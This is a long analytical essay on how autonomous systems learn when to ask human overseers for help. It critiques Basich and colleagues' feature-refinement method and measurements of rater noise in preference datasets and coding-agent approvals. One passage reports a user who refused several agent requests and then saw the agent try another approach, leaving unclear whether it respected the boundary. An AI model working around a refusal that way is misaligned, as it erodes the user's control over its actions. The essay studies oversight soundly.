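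The ranking in step 4 can miss features that matter only in combination, as in the earlier example of offices and storerooms. For this reason, Basich and colleagues define a discriminator as a set of features, and they suggest trying larger and larger sets until one works. Trying larger sets finds more combinations but also gives irrelevant features more chances to fit by luck.

Steps 5 and 6 use the same held-back data to choose the best candidate and to approve it. This is harmless in the 2020 tests, where only the top-ranked candidate goes forward. But with ten candidates, the chance that at least one useless rule gets all eight held-back answers right rises from 0.4% to about 4%. A designer comparing many candidates should keep a third set of data for the final check.

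### How large an improvement to require

The last two versions score predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. In 2021, a feature had to raise the coefficient by at least 0.05, to a value above 0.5. The 2022 driving tests required an improvement of 0.2. Basich and colleagues warn that a strict rule may miss features that affect only a few states.

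Suppose the held-back data contain 1,000 answers. The current profile correctly predicts 100 refusals but misses another 10, all because it lacks one feature. Adding that feature would raise the profile's coefficient from 0.948 to 1. This improvement of 0.052 would narrowly pass the 2021 rule but fall far short of the 2022 rule, which would require the feature to explain about 48 missed refusals, even if these 10 are the most dangerous cases. A separate test on the affected state would be a fairer way to assess rare features.

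### Two meanings of epsilon

The symbol ε means different things in different papers. In 2020 it is the noise rate, so an overseer with ε = 0.05 gives the expected answer at least 95% of the time. From 2021 it is the overseer's reliability, and Basich and colleagues call the same person "0.95-consistent". Under the 2020 definition, an ε of 0.95 would mean the overseer could be wrong 95% of the time.

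The papers also define a slack, δ, and call a state indiscriminate if no signal has a predicted probability above 1 − δ. Both campus tests give δ as 0.95. Taken literally, a state would be indiscriminate only if its most likely signal had a probability of 5% or less, which is impossible because the most likely of four signals always has a probability of at least 25%. The intended value is probably δ = 0.05, which would require the profile to be 95% confident in a signal.

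### Deliveries on a simulated campus

Basich and colleagues tested the 2020 version on a simulated campus with doors and crosswalks. The planner started with only the traffic at each crosswalk and whether each door was open. The simulated overseer also used crosswalk visibility, door size, and whether doors opened by pushing or pulling. The robot could detect all of these, as well as door colour and whether a street was one-way, which the overseer ignored.

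To make the task harder, the researchers correlated the irrelevant features with the real causes. In one building, door colour matched door size perfectly. Street type matched visibility at every crosswalk but one.

When each delivery had a random start and destination, the refined system added only features that the overseer used. It reached nearly 100% *level-optimality*, the share of states where a system uses the level that would be best if it could predict the overseer perfectly. The standard system, with its fixed features, improved by only a few percentage points.

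A second test repeated the same delivery every time. The refined system again did much better on the states it visited than the standard system, which stayed below 40% and ended more than 40 points behind despite receiving over 100 more signals. But the refined system never added a feature for crosswalks. The route included only one crosswalk, and the visibility there was always the same, so no amount of feedback from that route could show that visibility mattered. If the robot were then sent to a crosswalk at a blind corner, it would have no reason to treat that crosswalk differently.

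Variety also lets the robot tell whether colour or size matters. Suppose every heavy door so far has been blue, and then the robot finds a blue door that is light in weight and the overseer approves. An overseer who is right 97.5% of the time would approve with that probability if size matters, but with a probability of only 2.5% if colour matters. One answer favours size by 39 to 1, and a second such door raises this to about 1,500 to 1. A robot that can't decide between two features should look for a case where they predict different responses. This requires far fewer answers than asking about more typical doors.

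Basich and colleagues argue that a real cause will always correlate with the answers at least as strongly as an irrelevant feature does. That is true of the complete set of causes but not of each one alone. Suppose light push doors, heavy push doors, light pull doors and heavy pull doors are equally common, and the overseer approves only light push doors. Weight and opening direction each have a correlation of 0.58 with the answers. If maintenance staff have put a yellow sticker on every door that is heavy or has to be pulled, the sticker has a correlation of 1. The robot would add the sticker first and stop looking for other features because its predictions would now be accurate. It would then make a mistake at the first new heavy or pull door without a sticker.

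### A stand-in for a cause the robot can't sense

The 2021 campus test went further by having the overseer consider pedestrian traffic, which the robot couldn't measure. The robot recorded only the time of day. Over 200 random deliveries, the system identified door size, the way doors opened and crosswalk visibility as relevant features, and it added the time of day as a substitute for pedestrian traffic.

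The refined system ended with roughly 100% level-optimality across all states, compared with about 93% for the standard system. The gap is small because most states contain no obstacle, so both systems could act alone there from the start. The number of signals shows the benefit more clearly, since the refined system needed fewer and fewer as it learned, while the standard system kept requesting them at the same rate.

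A stand-in feature works only while it tracks the real cause. If the robot learns that it may cross alone at eight in the evening, it will do so on graduation night, when the streets are full. On a public holiday, it will ask needlessly at an empty crossing. Basich and colleagues warn of this problem but suggest that such a feature may still be worth adding, which seems reasonable if the robot has a separate way to notice an unusual crowd.

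Basich and colleagues also tested a small physical robot on a route with several push and pull doors. At first, it took the shortest path and needed a person to open a pull door. After adding door type to its state, it avoided that door but tried another pull door nearby, because it hadn't yet established whether the overseer objected to all pull doors or only the first one. After one more refusal, it took a longer path with only push doors. This demonstration used a single route, but it shows why a robot needs examples from more than one place.

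### Simulated passengers with hidden rules

Basich and colleagues later tested refinement in two driving simulations. In the first, a car plans routes through a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. In the second, it must pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. All passengers in a simulation share some rules, which use features the planner already has. In the first simulation, for instance, every passenger takes over if the car tries to pass an obstruction on a single-lane road. Each passenger also has personal rules that depend at least partly on unused features.

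| Simulation | Passenger | Takes over or refuses when |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Cautious | It is snowing at night; the car overtakes in snow; it overtakes on a two-lane road in rain at night; or it reaches an intersection in rain at night |
| Routes | Conscientious | Another vehicle is behind and the car overtakes, waits at an intersection, or makes any other move at an intersection where there is other traffic |
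| Obstacle | Cautious | It is snowing, or raining at night |
| Obstacle | Conscientious | Another vehicle is behind and the car stops, or edges forward after being stuck |
| Obstacle | Rushed | The car stops, is stuck waiting, or has priority but doesn't go |

On the map, the car had six unused features: the weather, whether it was night, whether the car had been waiting, and whether there was a vehicle behind, to the left or to the right. For each passenger, the algorithm added only features that that passenger used. The car then chose the right level in every state it visited and needed far fewer signals than a car without refinement.

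In the obstacle simulation, the refined car reached 100% or nearly 100% on the states it visited, for all three passengers and with fewer than 50 signals. The car without refinement learned to hand over control in many states because it couldn't predict when the passenger would object. Handing over was right only in some weather, and it was hard to undo because a car that always hands over gets no further feedback. A system with a missing feature can therefore get stuck with the overseer either doing everything or watching nothing.

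These results are encouraging, but the tests are easier than real driving. They have six unused features instead of a hundred, so there is less chance that any irrelevant one fits by luck. The chance that at least one irrelevant feature would show the split of 12 approvals against 3 discussed earlier is less than 2%, compared with 25% for a hundred features. The passengers are also programs that follow fixed rules, and the car records everything those rules use. When the researchers looked at overrides by two safety drivers in a real prototype, no recorded feature came close to explaining them.

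The algorithm correctly learned when the Cautious passenger would take over, but it learned nothing about danger, because weather has no effect on how well the simulated car drives. Similarly, the Conscientious passenger may override a car that is waiting safely, just because somebody is behind it. Such rules are acceptable in a system that only needs to know when to hand over. The problem would be more serious if developers used the same features to decide which actions are safe.

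### When refinement is guaranteed to work

Basich and colleagues prove that the system eventually reaches a point after which no state is indiscriminate. The proof has three main conditions:

- The system records every feature that the overseer uses.
- For every state and action, the overseer gives the correct signal with at least the assumed reliability, and the pattern of answers doesn't change over time.
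- The system keeps receiving feedback about every combination of state and action.

The first condition failed in the 2021 campus test, although a stand-in feature made up for it. The third failed on the fixed delivery route, and it can also fail because of the system's own planning. On the map of Amherst, the car learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where it often needed help because of pedestrians and poor visibility. This saves the passenger trouble, but the car then gets less feedback in the places where its state is most likely to be missing a feature. A designer could correct this by occasionally sending the car through those places with a supervisor.

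The proof also has a gap. It assumes that as long as an indiscriminate state remains, some unused feature will qualify as a discriminator. But a discriminator must improve predictions by a fixed margin, and a feature that matters in only one rare state may never do so. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the useful feature failed the 2022 rule. It would fail again with ten times as much data in the same proportions, because the coefficients would be identical. The guarantee therefore needs a fourth condition, that the margin is small enough for every feature that matters to meet it.

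### Can a new feature make a state less predictable?

Adding a feature to fix one state also divides other states, including some that were already predictable. In 2020, Basich and colleagues accepted a discriminator only if it left no previously predictable state indiscriminate. The later papers drop this requirement and state instead that a predictable state can never become indiscriminate this way. *Competence-Aware Systems* argues that if a new feature divides a state, the old state no longer exists, so it can't have become indiscriminate.

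This is true of the old state but not of the new ones. Suppose a robot has 100 judgements about open doors, 90 of them approvals, and the designer requires 85% confidence, so the state is predictable. The robot then adds a feature to deal with closed doors, and the feature also happens to divide the open doors into two groups. One group has 80 approvals out of 80, and the other has 10 out of 20. The second group is indiscriminate, so the number of indiscriminate states has gone from zero to one. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the split, because the probability that all ten refusals would land in a random group of 20 is about 1 in 94 million.

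This is possible because the old state's approval rate is a weighted average of the new states' rates: 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. At least one new state must have a rate of 90% or higher, but one with few cases can be far below that.

The new feature is still an improvement. Before the split, the robot expected approval 90% of the time at every open door, including the 20 where the overseer refused half the time. Under the 15% rule from the driving simulation, it could have been allowed to go through all of them alone. Now it can act alone in the first group and keep asking in the second. The 2020 rule would have rejected this feature because the split revealed a problem that the average had hidden. The later papers were right to drop the rule, though their remark is wrong if it means that the number of indiscriminate states can't rise. The proof of convergence still holds because it concerns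 only what happens in the end.

### An overseer who is noisy in one kind of case

The 10 approvals out of 20 could mean that another feature is missing. They could also mean that the overseer is guessing, perhaps because the doors are glass and reflections make it hard to see whether anybody is standing behind them.

Noise that is the same everywhere mostly slows learning. Basich and colleagues varied the passenger's reliability in tests on the map of Amherst without refinement. The car needed roughly twice as many signals at 80% reliability as at 90% or 100%, but it still learned the right level for every state it could reach.

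Noise concentrated in one kind of case is harder to handle. An overseer who guesses at glass doors may still be 95% reliable on average, but the proof requires that reliability in every state. Even when the robot has added every relevant feature, approval of glass doors will stay near 50%. Step 2 will keep these doors on the list, because an overseer who slips only 5% of the time would almost never refuse 10 or more out of 20. The algorithm will keep searching for a feature that explains the conflicting approvals, though none exists, and each search gives an irrelevant feature another chance to pass by luck. Such a feature then divides the data for every state in the planner, not just glass doors.

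Lowering the required confidence for all states would be a poor solution. To stop the algorithm from flagging glass doors, the designer would have to accept predictions that are right only about half the time. The algorithm would then also stop flagging ordinary closed doors with 70% approvals, where the size feature really is missing.

The robot needs a separate noise rate for glass doors, which it can estimate by asking the overseer twice about each of, say, ten glass doors. If the overseer is guessing, the two answers will match for about five doors, and the robot should stop looking for features and give the overseer a better view. If the overseer is 95% reliable and using a feature the robot lacks, the answers will match for about nine. The robot should then keep looking for the feature, or get a new sensor if nothing it records explains the answers.

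None of the three papers includes this test, and their experiments didn't need it because the simulated overseers were equally reliable in every kind of state. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 dissertation, extends the design to several human operators whose condition can change. This could help with an overseer who starts guessing when tired, if the system can detect the tiredness, but it would not help with glass doors, where even a rested overseer can't see enough to judge.

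## What real people's repeated ratings and overrides show

Researchers choose the noise rate of a simulated overseer, but they have to measure it in real people. The natural way is to find cases where one person judged the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for such cases and concluded that many ratings express no real preference. If so, a learner that looks for a missing feature behind every conflict will waste much of its effort. However, some of the conflicts they found probably have more to do with how the ratings were collected than with a lack of preference.

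For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then chatted with some of 21 language models. These participants scored replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts once, from 0 to 100.

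Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%).

### Identical replies in PRISM

Of the 136 "near-identical" PRISM pairs, 135 have the same prompt, but only 65 also have the same reply. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one reply better.

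The same problem probably affects the more striking finding that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix, 55% of which count as inconsistent. PRISM has up to four replies to each of its 8,011 opening prompts, or about 48,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt. If most of the wider pool is made up of these pairs, the 55% mostly measures how often people preferred one reply to another.

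For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the same model had given the same reply to the same prompt, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | What they think happened | Cases | Average gap in points | What they advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real opinion | 25 | 36.5 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out | 14 | 33.1 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
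| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the reply or misused the scale | 4 | 31.0 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled | The rater cared about the issue but hadn't made up their mind | 1 | 22.0 | Keep the rating for training |

The 57% figure doesn't show how many ratings, or even how many inconsistent ratings, express no opinion. The researchers chose these cases because the scores conflicted, and they accept that such a sample can't show how common non-attitudes are. They also sorted the cases by judging, among other things, whether anybody could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They put all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges among the non-attitudes and take this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but the pattern follows almost directly from how they sorted the cases.

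A bigger problem is that many of the 44 may be ratings made together, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings on different occasions. In PRISM, the opening prompt goes to four different models, and the rater scores their replies together. The highest-scoring model then continues the conversation and gives two replies at each turn, which the rater also scores together. So if one model gave the same reply twice, both copies may well have been on the same screen.

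Some of the published examples are hard to explain any other way. In one, the user thanks the chatbot, which replies that it was happy to give tips on investing money. In another, the chatbot agrees to move on from a discussion of slavery. A model is unlikely to have repeated either reply word for word in a separate conversation.

When PRISM raters gave different scores to identical replies on one screen, they may sometimes have left one slider untouched. An untouched slider sits at 50, and Kirk and colleagues found a spike in PRISM's scores at exactly that value. Of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print, four include a score of 50. The reply about investing, for instance, got 100 and 50. Perhaps the rater scored one copy and ignored the other, in which case the 50 isn't a judgement.

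The greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100 must have appeared in at least two turns, because a single turn never contains three replies from one model. The 50 may again be an untouched slider. The 10 and the 100 could reflect carelessness, or they could depend on the other replies on the screen. A rater who uses the slider to rank four greetings might give a plain one 10 beside three friendlier ones, and 100 beside three broken ones. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it compared only the prompt, the reply and the model, and didn't include the neighbouring replies as a feature.

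Kirk and colleagues had done their own check on identical replies, which included cases where the scores agreed. They found 44 opening prompts (the matching number is a coincidence) to which one person received the same reply more than once, usually from closely related models. The median gap between the scores was 1 point and the average was 5.8. The gap was no more than 6.25 points in three quarters of cases, so fewer than a quarter would meet the 15-point definition of inconsistency. They suggest treating scores less than 5 to 10 points apart as a tie.

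When different people rated the same reply to the same prompt, their scores spanned 35.4 points on average. This probably overstates how much people differ from one another relative to how much they contradict themselves, because they saw the reply next to different alternatives. Ratings of identical replies on one screen also can't show whether a person would give the same score next week. PRISM is therefore weak evidence for or against stable preferences.

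### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful.

The 35.7% figure combines all seven. About 106 of its 240 "inconsistent" ratings come from people who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. The paper's appendix counts these same ratings as consistent. (The main text defines the category differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the totals.)

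The equivalent pairs are a better test. People's scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases, or 16.7%. The three pairs gave quite different results.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average score, first prompt | Average score, second prompt | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
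| Running a nuclear reactor unsafely | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater gave 100 to the first reactor prompt and 0 to the second. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to surface wording, since both prompts ask how to push a reactor while defeating its safety systems. But across 91 people, the first prompt scored almost 15 points higher on average. Independent mistakes would tend to cancel out across that many people, so the raters as a group responded to some difference between the prompts.

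That difference may have been deliberate. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. If the two reactor prompts came from the same original, the model was meant to make one more harmful than the other. Many raters may have noticed a difference that the researchers missed by grouping the two prompts together, much as the robot grouped light and heavy doors.

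The prompts about security flaws look more like a case of noise. Their average scores were almost the same, but more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart, some favouring one prompt and some the other. We can't tell how much of this comes from the wording, because a rater's two scores might differ by that much just as often if the prompts were identical. A follow-up survey of 15 people doesn't settle this, because it also compared reworded prompts. It found a significant shift for one pair out of two.

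The clearest errors are in the pairs where one prompt was worse. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version with injuries. It is hard to think of values that would justify this order. However, a single researcher decided which prompt was worse, and some of the other pairs are more debatable. In one question about self-injury, the user says they want to avoid the risks, which a suspicious rater might read as an excuse.

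### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points. These changes would matter a great deal to a developer, but the finding relies on a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't use repeated ratings or even similar prompts.

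The measure groups prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, it divides the variance of their scores within a theme by the variance within random groups of their scores. A ratio near 1 supposedly means the rater has weak preferences or none, and a ratio near 0 means they are consistent.

Suppose there are five prompts about self-harm and five about privacy, each set ranging from harmless to dangerous. A careful rater scores each set 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and gets a ratio of about 1. Another rater looks only at the topic, gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20, and gets a ratio of 0. Filtering raters by this ratio would remove the careful rater and keep the one who ignored the details.

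This could also explain why the raters with low ratios found the prompts more harmful. Somebody who reacts only to an alarming topic will overrate the harm in harmless questions about it. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the pattern as evidence that unstable raters are too permissive, but their data fit both explanations.

The headline numbers are also too large. The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In the appendix's simulated panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The reported 18.6% may combine the two, which add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

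Some verdicts would change whichever raters a developer removed, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. Averaging over many simulated panels reduces this problem, but we would still need to know how many verdicts change when half of the raters are removed at random. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that number, and they leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

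### Steady raters who answer different questions

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters who interpret "helpful" differently from one another, but each consistently, will all pass a repeat test even though they are answering different questions.

Comparing how often raters contradict each other with how often they contradict themselves would reveal a steady difference between two raters, but not whether they have different values or just read a word in the question differently. A developer might let the chatbot adapt to each user if their values differ, but it would be better to rewrite the question if only their readings differ.

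In PRISM, three people rated the reply "yes" to the question "Does God exist?", and their average scores were 71, 17 and 17. The low scores could come from atheists, from believers who think a chatbot shouldn't take sides, or from people who wanted more than one word. Repeating the question would not help tell these reasons apart, because all three raters might give the same scores again.

One way to investigate is to look for groups of people who rate most items alike but differ on particular ones, a method psychologists call *differential item functioning*. Another is to interview raters about how they understood the question. Both take much more work than inserting a few repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues reserve them for the most important datasets.

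### Asking again after a delay

Two other studies from 2026 did ask people to judge the same thing again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want chatbots to use memory, had 10 people compare the same pairs of replies again after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a settled preference and is equally likely to choose against it each time, this implies a noise rate of 20%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

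This noise rate is high enough that the six refusals out of 30 in the earlier example are no evidence of a missing feature.

People repeated their choice less often when their first preference was weak. When they had called one reply only slightly better, they chose the same side again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), compared with 34 of 46 (74%) for the rest. The numbers are small, and 17 of 29 is consistent with chance. The researchers still tested their models only on the strong preferences. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it would be a bad way to look for missing features, since a rater may hesitate because the right answer depends on something that neither reply mentions.

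Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* were much steadier. They judged how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, and no one changed a repeated rating by more than one point, though two random answers would be that close about half the time. Different raters agreed less well, with correlations of 0.69 for similarity in form and 0.45 for similarity in meaning. People may have had their own fairly stable ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

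The two studies use different scales, so we can't compare their noise rates directly. But it makes sense that people are more consistent when they judge how similar two texts are than when they say which one they prefer. A learner that has measured its overseer's noise rate on one kind of question shouldn't assume the same rate for another.

### Overrides by safety drivers

Most working systems have no planned repeat ratings, only a record of what people did. In a small example from *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich and colleagues looked at when two safety drivers took over from a prototype self-driving car and calculated how strongly these overrides correlated with the features the car had recorded.

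The article's text gives every correlation as 0.4 or less in size, but its table includes one of −0.549. If the table is right, that feature accounts for about 30% of the variation in the overrides, a meaningful share but far too little to predict what the driver will do.

It is tempting to conclude that the drivers were responding to something the car didn't record. Basich and colleagues give black ice and an obstacle in dense fog as examples of dangers that a robot's sensors may miss. But weak correlations fit noise just as well. Suppose that overriding is right in half of all cases, and consider two drivers:

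- The first driver should override whenever a recorded feature is present, but does the wrong thing 30% of the time.
- The second never makes a mistake but responds to an unrecorded danger, which matches the recorded feature 70% of the time.

The correlation is 0.4 in both cases. The first car needs a more careful driver or more data, while the second needs a new sensor.

Rare overrides make correlations even harder to interpret. Suppose a driver overrides on 2% of occasions, always with a pedestrian nearby, and a pedestrian is nearby on 20% of occasions. The correlation is then only 0.29, because the driver doesn't override on 90% of the occasions with a pedestrian nearby. Something else must have mattered when the driver did override, or the driver was inconsistent, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

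Showing the drivers recordings of the same moments again would help, unless they had reacted to something a video doesn't show, such as the feel of the tyres slipping on ice.

### Approval rates for coding agents

Coding agents produce far more feedback than test vehicles do. The published rates vary enormously, mainly because they count different things.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, as mentioned earlier. But they reject 39% of its plans, according to Hyrax, a website that summarised the company's data. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual commands by reflex. That may be partly true, but users may also reject a plan just because they want changes before work begins. Once they accept a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable.

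*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. They pushed back much more often after the agent had finished, correcting it after about 46% of prompts. Counting only interruptions would therefore make users seem much more satisfied than they were.

Work of different quality can also draw objections at similar rates. Users objected about equally often whether they shared the coding with the agent or left all of it to the agent, even though the fully delegated work introduced 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Users may not have noticed the vulnerabilities, or they may have objected to other things.

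*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users of Anthropic's agent turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often. New users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. jc-aiwiki, which summarises the same research, puts the figure at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, while their interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, so their greater use of automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean they are less careful.

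Automatic approval can badly mislead a learner. Suppose users refuse 3% of the requests they see, then turn on automatic approval in 40% of their sessions. If all sessions are equally long, the refusal rate in the log will fall to 1.8%, although nobody's judgement has changed. The log will also contain apparent conflicts, where a user refused a command in one session and was recorded as approving it in another without seeing it.

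These rates show how much of people's time the prompts take up, and a sudden change in them may mean that a new version of the agent behaves differently. But with only one answer per situation, they can't show how many approvals were mistakes or how many refusals had a reason that the agent missed.

The corrections may be more informative than the approvals and refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent edit a file gives it one bit of information. If the user adds that another team maintains the file, the agent learns the missing feature without having to infer it statistically.

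### What a log needs to record

A developer who wants to separate noise from missing context has to plan for it before collecting the data, because many details that would distinguish the two are easy to save at the time but impossible to recover later.

- The log should contain the exact action and enough of the situation to show it again, including the user's instructions, the earlier steps and the state of the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a general tool rather than a literal command. If the log is equally vague, deleting a temporary file and deleting a database could both appear as "run command", and the log itself would create perceptual aliasing.
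- It should save what was on the screen, including any neighbouring options and the starting position of a slider. Without these details in the analysis, we can't tell whether PRISM's conflicting greetings reflect carelessness or context.
- It should distinguish a person's answer from an automatic one. Some systems approve everything inside a protected area, and others follow rules that the user set long ago. An unanswered request or an untouched slider is not a judgement and needs its own code.
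- An anonymous but stable identifier for the overseer makes it possible to separate self-contradiction from disagreement between people. The time of the request, the time taken to answer and the number of earlier prompts in the session help to detect fatigue.
- Where the interface lets people edit a request or explain a refusal, the log should keep the change or the comment. Someone who changes "delete all logs" to "delete logs older than a year" has shown which detail was wrong.
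- It should also record how far a refusal extends. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, only to see the agent try another approach. The person couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. If a user refuses one command because of its purpose and later approves a different command without realising that it has the same purpose, the answers will look inconsistent unless the log connects the two.
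- What happened afterwards can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the overseer's judgement, such as whether the user undid the change or the program stopped working.

Even a perfect log needs some planned repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If a rater's answers really change 20% of the time, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is enough to identify most people who answer at random but not to rank the other raters. Pooling 500 repeats reduces the margin to 3.5 points, but only for the average rater.

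If people approve 97% of requests, a random sample of 100 will include only about three refusals. It would be better to repeat most of the refused requests along with a sample of similar approved ones, and to record each request's chance of selection so that the developer can correct for the uneven sampling.

A busy programmer may not want to answer the same prompt twice during a task, so the repeats could go into a short review at the end of the week. People might answer less carefully there because nothing depends on the second answer, or more carefully because they aren't in a hurry. The developer can check for this by adding a few requests with an obvious right answer. The review also has to show the same information as the original prompt, without additions such as a list of affected files.

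## Experiments that change what the rater or the model can see

A researcher who suspects that a particular fact is missing can test this by supplying it. If one person approves a door because they assume it is light, and another refuses it because they assume it is heavy, telling both of them the weight should end the disagreement. If they disagreed because one of them slipped, knowing the weight shouldn't help much. The same test works on a model. Adding the missing fact to its input should let it predict the conflicting answers, but not random slips.

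However, extra information can reduce disagreement even if its absence wasn't the cause, because it may make people read more carefully. Suppose pairs of raters disagree 42% of the time about which of two replies is better, but only 20% of the time after reading a description of the user. If raters who read an equally long but irrelevant description disagree 35% of the time, greater care explains about 7 points of the drop and the content explains the other 15.

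The added context can also push raters towards one answer. If they learn that the user wants a short reply, nearly all of them will pick the shorter one, including those who had chosen at random without thinking about length. Before revealing this preference, the researcher would have to ask raters what they had assumed, to find out whether their original answers depended on the missing fact.

### Describing the user to raters

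Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, studied questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best reply depends on who is asking. For each query, they had language models write an average of about nine follow-up questions, such as whether the user has hypertension, along with answers. Three people compared two chatbots' replies to each of 100 queries, for three pairs of chatbots. Some raters saw only the query and the replies, while others also saw the follow-up answers. In a third condition, the chatbots had the follow-up answers too and wrote new replies. Language models also rated the replies in all three conditions.

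The table gives the average share of raters who chose the majority's answer.

| Raters | Chatbots compared | No context | Context for raters | Context for raters and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| People | Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Language models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
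| Language models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Language models | Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

All six changes for people are increases, so context probably helped, but only one is statistically significant (Claude and Llama, with context for raters and chatbots). All six increases for language models are significant.

People agreed little even with context. Three raters who call a tie 10% of the time and otherwise choose at random would score about 69% on this measure, or 75% if they never call a tie. The chatbots in each pair had similar rankings, so many raters may have had no real preference between the replies.

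The replies stay the same only in the condition where raters alone get the context. People's agreement rose by 3 to 5 points in that condition, but greater care could explain some of the rise, because raters with context had to check each reply against every follow-up answer before choosing and the other raters did not. The language models had no separate checklist to fill in first, and their agreement rose by 8 to 11 points, so the context itself probably mattered, at least for them.

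Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can reverse which chatbot wins. But when people judged the same replies with and without context, they preferred the same chatbot in every pair. Their preference changed only when the chatbots wrote new replies. GPT-4o, for instance, lost 40% to 49% with its original replies and won 53% to 33% with its new ones. When language models judged the original replies, adding context changed the winner in all three pairs, although one of these had been almost tied.

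For queries where one reply satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other, agreement was between 77% and 83% when context was provided. Malaviya and colleagues attribute these figures to people, but the no-context figures beside them are identical to the language models' figures, so both sets may come from the models.

### Giving the context to a reward model

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which missing context is the main cause of conflict. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two replies to each prompt and two contexts that favour opposite replies. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the essay about vitamins and history, and a student in a business competition should get the one about sales. Without the context, a model can't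 do better than 50% accuracy, because each reply is right in only one of the two contexts.

When the researchers added a one-sentence criterion, existing models chose the right reply between 68% and 92.5% of the time. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on similar examples reached 98.5%. When the context was instead a story about the user, the existing models were right 63% to 81% of the time and the trained model 96%. Adding context is much like giving the robot a weight sensor. It shows that a model can use the missing feature, but the researchers created the conflict themselves, so we can't infer how much of the conflict in real feedback comes from missing context.

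They also derived a bound on a model's error when it estimates how much better one reply is than another:

total error ≤ error with the true context + change caused by guessing the wrong context

Suppose opening a heavy door is 2 points worse than waiting. The model estimates the difference as −1.5 if it knows the door is heavy and +2 if it thinks the door is light. If it wrongly guesses that the door is light, the bound is 0.5 + 3.5 = 4 points. The 0.5 is the error in its estimate when it knows the door is heavy, and the 3.5 is the gap between its two estimates. A weight sensor would remove the 3.5, but reducing the remaining 0.5 would require better training.

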